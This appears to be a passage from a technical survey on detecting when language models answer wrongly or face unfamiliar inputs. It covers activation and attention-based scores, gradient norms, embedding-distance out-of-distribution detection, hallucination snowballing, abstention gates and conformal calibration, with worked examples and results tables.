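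Some of the voting heads depend on punctuation. Removing the full stop at the end of each option lowered Mistral's accuracy by 25 points on TruthfulQA and 35 on QASC, but made no difference on three other benchmarks. Many of the selected heads attend mainly to the last tokens, and Ho and colleagues think these heads respond to whether a statement is complete.

TruthfulQA is also a weak test. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) shows that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on its multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The true and false options differ in style. *Judging by the Cover* reports that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Norm Voting could not have learned these cues from a science quiz, but some heads might respond to them anyway. TruthfulQA now has a two-option version, described in *New improved multiple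 choice TruthfulQA*, whose answers are more alike in length and format. Testing on that version would show how much of the gain remains.

#### Ranking options and judging a single answer

Choosing between options is easier than deciding whether to trust one answer, because it only requires comparisons within a question. Suppose a head's norm tends to be larger for true statements, and the head gives these values for two questions:

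| | Right option | Wrong option | Wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Question B | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

The head picks the right option for both questions, so its accuracy is 100%. But both wrong answers to question B have larger norms than the right answer to question A, so no threshold can separate all the right answers from the wrong ones. Over all eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the AUROC is only 0.75. Topic and wording also affect the norm, and these effects largely cancel when comparing options for the same question, which share a topic and most of their wording, but not when comparing answers to different questions.

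A multiple-choice test also guarantees that one option is correct. If every option were wrong, the heads would still rank one of them highest. A model that writes freely produces a single answer, which may be wrong. Ho and colleagues list as a limitation that their method needs several candidate texts, so they cannot yet apply it to one generated answer. A system could sample several answers and use the heads to rank them, but when the model makes an associated error, all the samples may contain the same mistake.

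### Comparing scores that need no training

To judge single answers, a score must be comparable across questions. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues, 2026) compares several such scores that require no training on labelled answers. The comparison used five models and five datasets, covering trivia, questions that combine several facts, medical exams, fact-checking and mathematics. The table shows AUROCs for separating right from wrong answers, averaged over the datasets.

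| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-12B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean hidden state | 0.517 | 0.730 | 0.346 | 0.750 | 0.671 | 0.603 |
| Token entropy | 0.723 | 0.706 | 0.580 | 0.628 | 0.576 | 0.642 |
| Stated confidence | 0.543 | 0.645 | 0.708 | 0.762 | 0.613 | 0.654 |
| Attention spread | 0.536 | 0.733 | 0.815 | 0.821 | 0.800 | 0.741 |

Ostmeier and colleagues define the mean hidden state as the average final-layer hidden state and use it directly as a score. This is not a test of the activation norm, because positive and negative values cancel in an average. For example, the vector (5, −5) has an average of 0 and a norm of 7.1, while (1, 1) has an average of 1 and a norm of 1.4. The mean hidden state's low scores therefore do not show that the norm would fail.

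The direction of a raw statistic can change even within one model family. A classifier using the direction learned from Qwen3-8B would have done worse than guessing on Qwen3-1.7B, where the AUROC was 0.346.

The most successful score, which Ostmeier and colleagues call HeadEntropy, does have an expected direction. At each token, a head divides its attention over that token and the earlier ones, with weights p that sum to one. Its spread is

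attention spread = 1 − sum of p²

The spread of attention is 0 if all the attention goes to one token and 0.75 if it is divided equally among four. The score averages this spread over tokens and heads, and a higher score predicts a wrong answer. The reasoning is that further training would change widely spread attention more easily, so the model has probably not settled on a pattern for that input.

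Ostmeier and colleagues checked this reasoning on five training checkpoints of a small model, OLMo-2-1B, using 1,000 trivia questions. Between checkpoints, the spread fell more for questions whose answers had become much more probable than for the other questions. The difference was consistent but small, averaging 0.0035.

The score was barely better than chance in Llama-3.1-8B, the only one of the five models that did not write out its reasoning before answering. Only token entropy was clearly informative for that model. Attention spread can also increase with text length, since attention divided equally over n tokens has a spread of 1 − 1/n. If models reason for longer on harder questions, length could explain part of the result, and the baselines did not include length.

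It is unclear how the score compares with trained probes. A probe on hidden states averaged 0.87 when Ostmeier and colleagues trained and tested it on the same dataset. For probes tested on a new dataset, they report an average of 0.739 in the main text, about the same as attention spread, but 0.62 in an appendix.

Another comparison found little difference between a hidden-state probe and entropy, but it tested how well they predict unstable confidence rather than wrong answers. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, wrote physics problems with an irrelevant detail, such as the area of the laboratory floor, and varied only that detail. On half of the problems, changing it made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct clearly less confident in the correct answer, though a model can lose confidence in this way and still answer correctly. A linear probe predicted which problems these were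 with an AUROC of 0.760, compared with 0.727 for a classifier trained on token entropy. Mishra and colleagues consider the two to be on a par.

### The gradient norm is a different quantity

Some studies of correctness use the gradient norm instead of the length of an activation vector. The gradient norm measures how strongly the model's output would respond to small changes in its weights. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) uses it to estimate uncertainty that comes from having too little training data.

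Their argument starts from the idea that limited data leave the right values of the weights uncertain. If plausible changes to the weights would alter the probability of an answer a great deal, the model's training has not settled that answer. Let p be the average probability of the answer's tokens, and let g be the list of rates at which p changes with each weight. If the uncertainty of each weight is independent and has the same variance σ², then approximately

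variance of p = σ² × ‖g‖²

For a model with two weights and gradient g = (0.3, 0.4), the squared gradient norm is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. A large gradient norm signals uncertainty, whereas small activation norms are hypothesized to signal unfamiliarity. Computing the gradient also requires a backward pass through the model after it has answered.

Grünefeld and colleagues tested the score on four language models. They combined it with the average of p(1 − p) over the answer's tokens, where p is each token's probability. This average is highest when the probabilities are near one half. They compared it with P(True), a score based on asking the model whether its own answer is correct.

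| Score | AUROC on TriviaQA | AUROC on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient norm | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Average of p(1 − p) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Both combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The gradient norm alone was close to chance at predicting wrong answers on ordinary trivia. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that models can be equally confident in right and wrong answers to such questions, so uncertainty about the weights is a poor predictor of correctness. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, combining the gradient norm with the other score improved prediction slightly.

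Softmax also limits what the gradient norm can detect. With two possible tokens, the gradient of a token's probability equals p(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between their logits. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Other things being equal, the squared gradient norm is therefore more than 600 times smaller at p = 0.99, even if the answer is wrong. Because the gradient norm depends on confidence, it is likely to miss confident mistakes for the same reason that output probability does.

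It also transferred badly between models. A classifier that Grünefeld and colleagues trained on the scores of three models did no better than chance on the fourth, and sometimes the relationship between gradient norm and correctness was reversed.

### Is a partial signal enough?

A signal that misses associated errors could still be useful, since most of the errors Cheang and colleagues collected were unassociated. At one threshold, their probe on LLaMA-3-8B caught 87% of unassociated errors and wrongly flagged 7.5% of correct answers. We can use these figures to estimate roughly how useful the signal would be if we assume that a system withholds every flagged answer, that the probe works equally well for popular and unpopular subjects, and that it flags associated errors at the same rate as correct answers.

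| Per 100 questions | Most popular subjects | Least popular subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers before filtering | 52 | 5 |
| Right answers that remain | 48 | 4.6 |
| Associated errors that remain | 13 | 0.9 |
| Unassociated errors that remain | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| Share of remaining answers that are right | 73% | 26% |

For popular subjects, the filter would raise accuracy from 52% to 73% while withholding only about four right answers, which supports the case for a partial signal. But about three quarters of the remaining errors would be associated ones, and neither a stricter threshold nor output probability would remove many of them. Users may also trust these wrong answers more because they have passed a check.

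For the least popular subjects, the filter would remove most errors, but the remaining answers would still be more likely to be wrong than right. This happens because right answers are so rare in this group, not because of the probe's blind spot. The probe misses 13% of unassociated errors, and even those outnumber the right answers.

Knowing that a blind spot exists also does not tell a developer which answers fall into it. The developer could repeat the attention-blocking test on each new answer, since the test does not require the correct answer. A large shift would show that the model had relied on an association with the name, but not that the association was right. LLaMA-3-8B's answers above the cut-off included 1,406 errors and fewer than 3,506 correct answers, so more than 28% were wrong. Cheang and colleagues recommend checking the answers against outside sources to separate the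 errors from the correct answers.

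## What changes when the model writes its answer token by token?

An image classifier receives one picture, computes one feature vector at its last hidden layer and picks one label from a fixed list. Its developers usually have the training pictures, so they can measure the typical vector for each label. Language models that write answers differ on all of these points.

Each token a language model writes is added to the input it uses to produce the next one. Many output sequences can be correct, since "1984" and "He was born in 1984" both answer the question of when LeBron James was born. The model computes a hidden state for every token, so a score can come from any one of them or from an average. The vocabulary is a fixed set of classes, but these are fragments of text rather than kinds of answer. The hidden states that precede the token "the" come from texts on every subject, so averaging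 them doesn't help much in judging what is familiar. A developer can easily describe a model's training distribution only if the model was fine-tuned on a narrow collection of texts.

### Which token to read

In most current language models, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and earlier ones. In the question "When was the player Wilson Brown born?", the model has not yet processed "born" when it reaches the end of the name. A score taken there can reflect whether the model recognises the name, but not whether it has stored the player's birth date. By the end of the prompt, the model has processed the whole question, but a score can reflect a particular answer only if it is taken on the answer's tokens, after the model has written at least part of the answer.

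Short answers show how much the choice matters. *ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trains a small classifier to judge whole answers from how each layer updates the hidden state. It then applies the classifier to single tokens, where a value near 1 means "probably correct". The values below come from three of the paper's examples, with the averages calculated from the published token scores.

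| Answer | Correct? | Main content token | Last token, a line break | Lowest token | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18.5 hectares | no | "hectares": 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| The Vietnam War draft. | no | "Vietnam": 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| The Cree. | yes | "Cree": 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.58 |

Only the content token clearly separates the right answer from the wrong ones. The line break looks correct in all three answers, and so does the full stop after "draft", at 0.99. Taking the lowest token score in each answer does not help, because a blank space after the full stop scores 0.03 in one answer and 0.06 in another. The average is near 0.5 for all three answers.

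The content token is also hard to identify. The correct area was 100 hectares, so the first answer had the right unit but the wrong number. Yet the digit "8" scored 0.99 and the unit scored 0.04, perhaps because the hidden state reflects the whole number only after the model has finished writing it. Three examples are too few to measure accuracy, but they illustrate why a score that works on whole answers may fail at a token chosen in advance.

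Averaging norms over tokens can make the result depend on the length of the text. If the first token has a norm of 1,500 because of massive activations and every other token has a norm of 30, the average norm is 177 over 10 tokens and 45 over 100, although the model's knowledge hasn't changed. Leaving out the first token solves this problem, but another arises when researchers average the vectors and then take the norm. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a norm of 1, but their average, (0.5, 0.5), has a norm of 0.71. For n vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, the norm of the average is 1/√n. A long, varied answer can therefore have a small averaged vector even if normalisation has given every token's vector the same length.

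### Distance from the training texts

Ren and colleagues made the main early attempt to extend out-of-distribution (OOD) detection from classifiers to text generation. Their models had an encoder, which reads the source text, and a decoder, which writes the summary or translation. They averaged the encoder's final hidden states into one input embedding and the decoder's into one output embedding. Because text generation has no classes, they fitted a single normal distribution to the embeddings of the training inputs and another to those of the training outputs. The score for a new embedding z is MD(z), its squared Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the corresponding distribution.

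A text can be far from the centre for reasons that have nothing to do with its domain, such as an odd layout. Ren and colleagues therefore fitted a background distribution to general web text and subtracted the distance from that:

relative distance(z) = MD(z) − MD₀(z)

where MD₀ is the distance from the background. A positive value means that the text fits the background better than the training data.

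In a made-up example with two coordinates, the training texts centre on (0, 0) and the background web texts on (0, 3), with a variance of 1 in every direction. An oddly formatted training article at (3, 0) has a squared distance of 9 from the training centre, while an article from another publisher at (0, 2.5) has only 6.25, so plain distance wrongly ranks the training article as less familiar. Their squared distances from the background centre are 18 and 0.25. Subtracting these gives relative distances of −9 and 6, which correctly rank the training article as more familiar.

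In this example, the first coordinate cancels, and the relative distance reduces to 6 times the second coordinate, minus 9. Ren and colleagues prove that whenever the two distributions have the same covariance, the score becomes a position along one direction, as in a linear probe. Their method estimates the two covariances separately, so it can also use differences in spread.

The distributions for the summariser were fitted to 10,000 BBC articles and 10,000 web documents. The table gives AUROCs for separating other texts from BBC articles.

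| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 news publishers | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Input distance | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Relative input distance | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Output distance | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Relative output distance | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

Subtracting the background helped most where the shift was small. Output embeddings did better than input embeddings on the news articles, and Ren and colleagues suggest this is because poor summaries, with repeated or irrelevant text, look very different from the reference summaries. In translation, input embeddings did slightly better. The relative input distance had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.97 for the Koran, software texts and film subtitles, compared with 0.34 to 0.66 for perplexity.

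Perplexity can miss a bad summary because a stock sentence, such as a copyright notice, can be easy to predict even when it has nothing to do with the article. Ren and colleagues treat perplexity as an estimate of uncertainty from noise or ambiguity, and embedding distance as one of uncertainty from missing training data.

#### Choosing which outputs to keep

A developer may want to keep good summaries of unfamiliar articles and withhold only the bad ones. To test whether the scores could separate the two, Ren and colleagues had people rate 100 summaries from each of four collections. They compared the ratings with each score using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. They also tested a combined score that added the percentile ranks of perplexity and distance, so a summary at the 30th percentile on one and the 90th on the other scored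 120.

| Score | Correlation with quality, BBC only | All four collections |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative output distance | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Sum of the two ranks | 0.250 | 0.415 |

Distance was almost useless for ranking BBC summaries but better than perplexity on the mixture. This was partly because quality fell as the collections became less familiar, from an average of 0.70 for the BBC to 0.62 for CNN and the Daily Mail, 0.45 for Reddit and 0.38 for the dialogues. Withholding summaries based on the combined score removed the dialogues and Reddit stories first, and almost no news articles until about 30% of all summaries had been withheld.

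A model can translate unfamiliar text well. The legal texts that no detection score flagged as out-of-distribution (OOD) had an automatic translation-quality score of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for held-out texts from the training collection. Missing them did no harm, and flagging them would have withheld good translations.

Ren and colleagues expected the method to work in models without a separate encoder, which include most current chatbots, but did not test it on them. The method also needs a collection of reference texts, and it is unclear which texts belong in it for a general assistant. A vector's length can distort the distances the method measures, as it can in image classifiers.

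### Texts that form several clusters

Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) argue in *RAINPROOF* that a single normal distribution describes text poorly. When they plotted the encoder's hidden states for translation models, the training texts formed several clusters, with the fitted centre between them. In one dimension, suppose half the training texts lie near −5 and half near 5, each group with a variance of 1. The overall variance is 26, so a typical training text has a squared distance from the centre, divided by the variance, of about 1. A new text at 0 has a distance of 0, so it looks more familiar than any training text, even though no training texts lie there. Classifiers avoid this problem by fitting one centre per class, but free text has no classes.

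The Mahalanobis distance still worked fairly well in their tests, with an average AUROC of 0.92 for sentences in another language (such as Catalan given to a Spanish model), 0.84 for unexpected dialogues and 0.78 for new subject matter such as medicine. Their own scores, which use output probabilities, reached 0.95, 0.86 and 0.86 at best. They tested only the plain distance, so the objection applies less clearly to Ren and colleagues' relative version. With BLOOMZ, a general multilingual model not specifically trained on German, the distance separated German from the model's languages with an AUROC of only 0.66.

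Darrin and colleagues also measured how withholding the flagged sentences affected translation quality. They used BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100, and set each threshold to withhold about 20% of ordinary sentences. On new subject matter, the Mahalanobis detector withheld 63% of the unfamiliar sentences, but average BLEU over the remaining sentences fell from 46.2 to 45.4. The models had translated the unfamiliar sentences almost as well as the ordinary ones, so removing them did not raise the average. Sequence likelihood withheld only 24% of the unfamiliar sentences but raised average BLEU to 50.9. When the unfamiliar sentences were in another language and the translations were very poor, the Mahalanobis detector raised average BLEU from 50.1 to 55.3.

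#### Comparing a model with its earlier self

If a developer has fine-tuned a general model on a narrow subject, the original model can stand in for the background distribution. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, use the ratio

S(x) = p_original(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

where each p is the probability the model assigns to the text x. Fine-tuning raises the probability of texts on the chosen subject, so a high ratio suggests that x is about something else. The score depends on output probabilities and is therefore not confidence-free, but it addresses the same problem as the relative distance.

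The ratio also reduces the effect of length. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a text of 10 tokens has a probability of about 0.001 and one of 100 tokens about 10⁻³⁰, so short texts look familiar whatever they contain. With long newsgroup posts as the familiar data, the raw likelihood from Llama 2 13B had an AUROC of 0.009 for detecting short film-review sentences, while the ratio had one of 1.000. The two collections differ in style as well as subject, which makes the task easier. On CLINC150, a set of short user requests where the unfamiliar ones come from the same domain as the familiar ones, the ratio reached about 0.92, compared with 0.98 for a Mahalanobis method that used the labels of the familiar classes.

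Questions to a chatbot are often too short for the ratio to work, so Zhang, Xiao and colleagues had the fine-tuned model write an answer and applied the ratio to different parts of the exchange. The table gives AUROCs for detecting general yes-or-no questions put to a mathematics model and a law model.

| Text scored | Mathematics model | Law model |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Answer | 0.61 | 0.89 |
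| Question and answer together | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| Answer, given the question | 0.75 | 0.13 |

Using the answer alone was the only option that stayed above 0.5 in every test. The best option for the mathematics model was the worst for the law model, so a developer would have to test the options on their own model. The answer can reveal that a question is outside a specialised model's subject because the model writes oddly there. For example, when asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, the mathematics model calculated that 30 of 50 states is 60%, multiplied back to 30 and answered "30".

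### Following the hidden state through the network

Distances at the last layer have a particular weakness in mathematics. The answer "2.5" could belong to a problem in algebra, geometry or probability, and numerical answers share the same few digits and symbols. Their final embeddings therefore lie close together even when the problems have little in common. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, look instead at the route the embedding takes through the layers. They average the answer's hidden states at each layer, compute the Mahalanobis distance f from the training data at that layer, and score how much it changes:

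trajectory volatility = average over layers of |f(layer) − f(previous layer)|

Distances of 10, 12, 11, 12 and 12 at five successive layers give a volatility of 1. Distances of 10, 12, 11, 30 and 12 give a volatility of 10, although both sequences end at 12.

Before defining the score, Wang and colleagues measured the norm of each layer's update in a 32-layer Llama 2 model fine-tuned on simple arithmetic problems. The updates were small up to about layer 20. They then grew, but soon shrank again for familiar problems while staying relatively large for unfamiliar ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if unfamiliar inputs produced weaker activations. The model's hidden state seems to settle early on familiar problems but keep changing on unfamiliar ones.

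The ICR score estimates whether each update comes mainly from attention or from the feed-forward step, which draws more on what the model learned in training. For the update Δ to a token's hidden state at one layer, Zhang, Hu and colleagues compute how far Δ extends along each context token's hidden state h:

projection on token j = Δ · hⱼ / ‖hⱼ‖

Softmax turns these projections into shares that sum to one. The ICR score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these shares and the attention weights. It is 0 when the two match and grows as they move further apart. A low score suggests that the update mostly follows attention, while a high score suggests that the feed-forward step dominates.

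On one dataset, the score from a single layer of Qwen2.5-7B separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.77. The ICR Probe averages the score over tokens and combines all the layers in a small trained classifier. Its AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.84 across three models and four datasets, and it was the best method in 10 of 12 comparisons. A probe on hidden states did better in the other two, both on TriviaQA. When training and test data came from different datasets, the ICR Probe's AUROC fell by an average of 8.6%, compared with 10.2% for the hidden-state probe.

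The formula removes the length of each context token's state but not the length of the update. For example, projections of 1 and 0 become shares of 73% and 27%, but doubling the update changes the shares to 88% and 12%. Part of the signal could therefore come from the update's norm. An ablation is consistent with this possibility. With equal weights in place of the attention weights, the probe still had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.80 in Gemma 2, compared with 0.80 to 0.84 for the full version. Comparing the probe with the update norm alone would settle whether the norm contributes to the signal.

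#### Counting directions across a text

The D-Score ignores overall size by design. Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026), in *D-Score*, put the hidden states of all the tokens in a text side by side in a matrix and compute its singular values. These measure how strongly the matrix extends in each of a set of perpendicular directions, from the largest, σ₁, downwards. The score counts the directions that are not much weaker than the strongest:

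D-Score = number of values σᵢ for which σ₁/σᵢ ≤ τ

where τ is a chosen tolerance. With τ = 10, the singular values 100, 40, 12 and 3 give a score of 3, because 100/3 is above 10. Doubling every hidden state leaves the score at 3. Raimondi and colleagues expect a higher count for false statements, on the theory that the model represents both the statement and whatever it knows against it.

The AUROC for detecting texts with at least one error was modest, at 0.63 to 0.67 on one collection of model-written texts and 0.57 to 0.62 on a collection of summaries. These figures use the best layer for each model, and in every case they were higher than those of an earlier hidden-state score. The comparison with perplexity and entropy on the first collection is less reliable because the published AUROCs for those baselines are identical for Llama 2 and Llama 3.

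Text length is a plausible alternative explanation. The score cannot exceed the number of tokens, and Raimondi and colleagues acknowledge that long or varied texts could raise it. Massive activations could strengthen this effect. If the first token's huge norm largely determines σ₁, each further token strengthens the other directions but barely changes σ₁, so longer texts will tend to have higher scores. The experiments don't include a length baseline.

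Another result supports their theory, at least weakly. Raimondi and colleagues asked each model directly whether a text contained an error, and removed the faulty texts it had failed to recognise. The AUROC for Llama 3 rose from 0.67 to 0.73, though on only 118 texts. Such a signal would depend on the model being able to recognise the error, so it should be weakest where the model knows nothing about the subject.

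### When an invented answer becomes context

If a model writes that Wilson Brown played for Cleveland, that claim becomes part of the input for its next sentence. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then justified it with further false claims. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. The models had some of the information needed to avoid these errors, but made them in support of an answer they had already given.

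In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured the effect in longer answers by checking each factual claim against the web. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, a claim was more likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim than after a supported one. The ratio of these two rates rose with model size, from 1.08 to 1.71. For the largest of these models, about 29% of claims were unsupported after a supported claim, which implies about 50% after an unsupported one. Difficult topics could produce runs of unsupported claims without any snowballing. The pattern remained when Chakrabarti kept only answers containing both supported and unsupported claims, but one part of an answer can still be harder than another.

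The study's claim that bigger models are less reliable is about how fast errors accumulate relative to the initial error rate. On one benchmark, the estimated share of unsupported claims rose from 63% at the start of an answer to about 72% at the end for the smallest Qwen3 model, and from 11% to about 28% for the 32B model. The larger model deteriorated far more in relative terms but was still much more accurate at the end.

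Signals based on output probabilities weakened after the first unsupported claim in a run. The entropy of the next-token probabilities jumped at that claim and lost half of the rise within one token. The disagreement with a stronger model, which Chakrabarti used as a reference, took three to five tokens to halve. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another than on the first in a run. There were nearly four times as many of these follow-on claims as first claims (10,900 against 2,858), so a detector tuned to the first mistake would miss many unsupported claims.

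Chakrabarti then adjusted the models' next-token probabilities to reduce the spread of their disagreement with the stronger model while keeping the average disagreement fixed. The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%. This is stronger evidence of a causal effect than the correlations, but the adjustment uses that model's probabilities at every step, so some of the stronger model's knowledge may have improved the answers directly.

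These measurements do not show whether activation signals fade too. Some plausibly would, because Cheang and colleagues could detect unassociated errors only when little information passed from an unfamiliar name to the end of the prompt. Once the model has written a team and a birthplace for Wilson Brown, attention can carry those details forward, and the hidden states may come to resemble those for a real player. A score read at the end of the prompt is fixed before the answer begins, so it cannot fade in this way or reflect a new mistake. A direct test would compare the same activation score on the first invented claim and on later ones, with supported claims at similar positions as a control.

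Hidden states in general also shift as text accumulates. *Shadows in the Attention* (2025) tracked Llama 3 8B over 15 rounds of added context. With relevant context, a cosine-based measure of drift rose from 0.193 in the first round to 0.212 in the last, and an entropy-based measure rose from 0.62 to 1.46. With irrelevant context, cosine drift was a similar 0.198 by the last round. A threshold set on short prompts may therefore stop working late in a conversation, even if the model's knowledge of the subject hasn't changed.

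### Long written reasoning

Many models now write hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, which makes it harder to reduce the text to one score. Suppose a detector gives 49 sound steps a score of 0.1 each and one faulty step 0.9. The average is 0.116, barely above the 0.1 a faultless chain would get. Using the highest score instead would catch the faulty step, but longer chains would then be more likely to cause false alarms. If each sound step has a 1% chance of triggering a false alarm, and the steps are independent, a faultless chain of 50 steps has a 39% chance of being flagged.

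Researchers have therefore begun to score the reasoning as it unfolds. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) treats the hidden states as a path and looks for the first step where the path departs from the usual transitions between sound steps. Its "teacher" score needs labels for the text under test, which makes it unusable in practice, so the paper trains a "student" to reproduce that score from the hidden states alone. The student needs only one forward pass and no second model to check each step.

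*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses separate judgements for a single step and for everything written so far. The two can differ because a model can correct a faulty step, and a sound step can rest on an earlier mistake. The method requires the model to write out its reasoning in explicit steps, and the best layers to read may vary between models.

Both methods read the hidden states during the reasoning, which should recover some of the information that Lugoloobi and colleagues' probe lacked at the end of the prompt. But they can flag a doubtful answer only after the model has spent compute on the reasoning.

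## How would such a signal be turned into abstention?

A detector gives each question a score. The simplest way to act on that score is with a gate, a rule outside the model that compares the score with a threshold and either releases the model's answer or replaces it with an abstention.

### Building a gate

The developer first chooses the layer and token at which to read the score, and checks whether unfamiliar questions score higher or lower there. These choices need labelled examples that are kept out of the final test, or the test will overstate how well the gate works. In *You Only Pass Once*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) used 4,000 labelled questions from each of four datasets. They computed a direction in the hidden states from 1,200, chose the layer and threshold with 800, and tested the result on the other 2,000. To choose the layer, they added the direction to the hidden state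 at one layer after another, measured how far this pushed the model towards replying that it lacked information, and picked the layer where this effect rose most steeply.

Suppose a model receives 1,000 questions, 200 of them about unfamiliar subjects. It gets all 200 of those wrong, along with 25% of the other 800, so 40% of its answers are wrong. At the chosen threshold, a gate catches 90% of the unfamiliar questions and wrongly flags 10% of the others, whether or not the model would have answered them correctly.

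| | Unfamiliar subjects | Familiar subjects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Withheld by the gate | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| Right answers given | 0 | 540 | 540 |
| Wrong answers given | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Of the 740 answers given, 200 (27%) are wrong, and 180 of those errors concern familiar subjects. A stricter threshold would barely lower the error rate. If it flagged 99% of the unfamiliar questions and 40% of the familiar ones, the model would withhold 518 answers, and 25.3% of the rest would still be wrong. Even a perfect familiarity detector would leave an error rate of 25%.

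The gate removes 200 wrong answers and 60 right ones, so it helps if a wrong answer does more than 0.3 times as much harm as a right one does good. For image classifiers, Kang and colleagues set the penalty for a wrong answer at four times the reward for a right one. With that penalty, declining every question would be better than using the gate, because answers must be right 80% of the time to break even, and even those about familiar subjects are right less often than that.

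The developer must also decide what happens to flagged questions. If a search tool answers 80% of the 260 flagged questions correctly, the system can answer all 1,000 with an error rate of about 25%. A false alarm then triggers an unnecessary search instead of withholding an answer, so the developer can flag more questions. If the system declines instead, the gate may have to supply the refusal, since some models, such as Bielik, almost never refuse.

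#### Checking the gate again after a change

Changing the prompt can shift every score. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) studied models' verdicts on logic problems and found that worked examples in the prompt moved the threshold by 4.6 standard deviations but largely preserved the ranking. A gate would therefore need a new threshold after such a change.

A new model usually needs a new probe, because each model represents information in its own coordinates. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, partly solve this by describing each question with the angles between its hidden states and those of several hundred fixed reference examples, which any model can process. A probe trained on these angles in one model can then work in another without new labels. On average, it keeps at least 85%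 of its AUROC's margin over chance (0.50), so an AUROC of 0.90 would typically fall no lower than 0.84.

The loss in performance depends on the task. When the probe had to pick the correct answer from two options, its AUROC stayed at 0.96 on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, but fell from 0.89 to 0.73 on TruthfulQA. The angles also do not depend on the overall length of the vectors, so the method cannot transfer a gate based on a norm.

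A developer might instead reuse another model's list of unknown facts. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* found that 76% to 99% of the facts that one model lacked were also unknown to a model from a different family. This overlap is partly expected, because every model lacked at least 58% of the facts even for the most popular tenth of subjects. The models' tendency to decline also differed between Arabic and English, and the size of the difference varied by model, so developers should test abstention separately in each language.

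### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal calibration sets a threshold with a statistical guarantee. In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compute an uncertainty score for a model's answers to n calibration questions. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and set the threshold at the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where the developer chooses α. The system then answers a new question with a probability of at least 1 − α.

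With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.2, the threshold is the 80th lowest score. If a new question is of the same kind as the calibration questions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest 80, in which case the model answers.

This guarantee concerns only how often the system answers, and it holds even for a random score. A second guarantee concerns correctness:

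share of given answers that are right ≥ (1 − β) / (1 − α + 1/(n + 1)) × c/n

Here c is the number of calibration questions that the model answered correctly, and 1 − β is the share of right answers that the gate is sure to keep. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and the system answers half of the questions. A random score keeps half of the right answers, which gives a bound of about 60%, the same as the model's accuracy without a gate. A score that keeps 80% of the right answers gives a bound of about 96%.

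Both guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that the new question is statistically interchangeable with the calibration questions. A change in subject or in how the model runs can break this assumption. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) used conformal calibration to produce lists of candidate answers that should contain the right one 90% of the time. It tested eight small models on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of exam questions.

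When calibration and use had the same settings, the lists contained the right answer 90.2% of the time. When the settings differed, the average fell to 63.9%, and the worst result was 50.8%. Only the model's numerical precision and temperature differed. Temperature sharpens or flattens the output probabilities, and Doula and Mühlhäuser computed their scores from these, so it affected the scores directly. A score read from the hidden state at the end of the prompt would not depend on temperature, but it could still change with numerical precision.

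The guarantees also hold on average over all questions. In the worked example, 27% of the answers the model gives are wrong, including all 20 about unfamiliar subjects.

#### Why a weak score leads to more abstention

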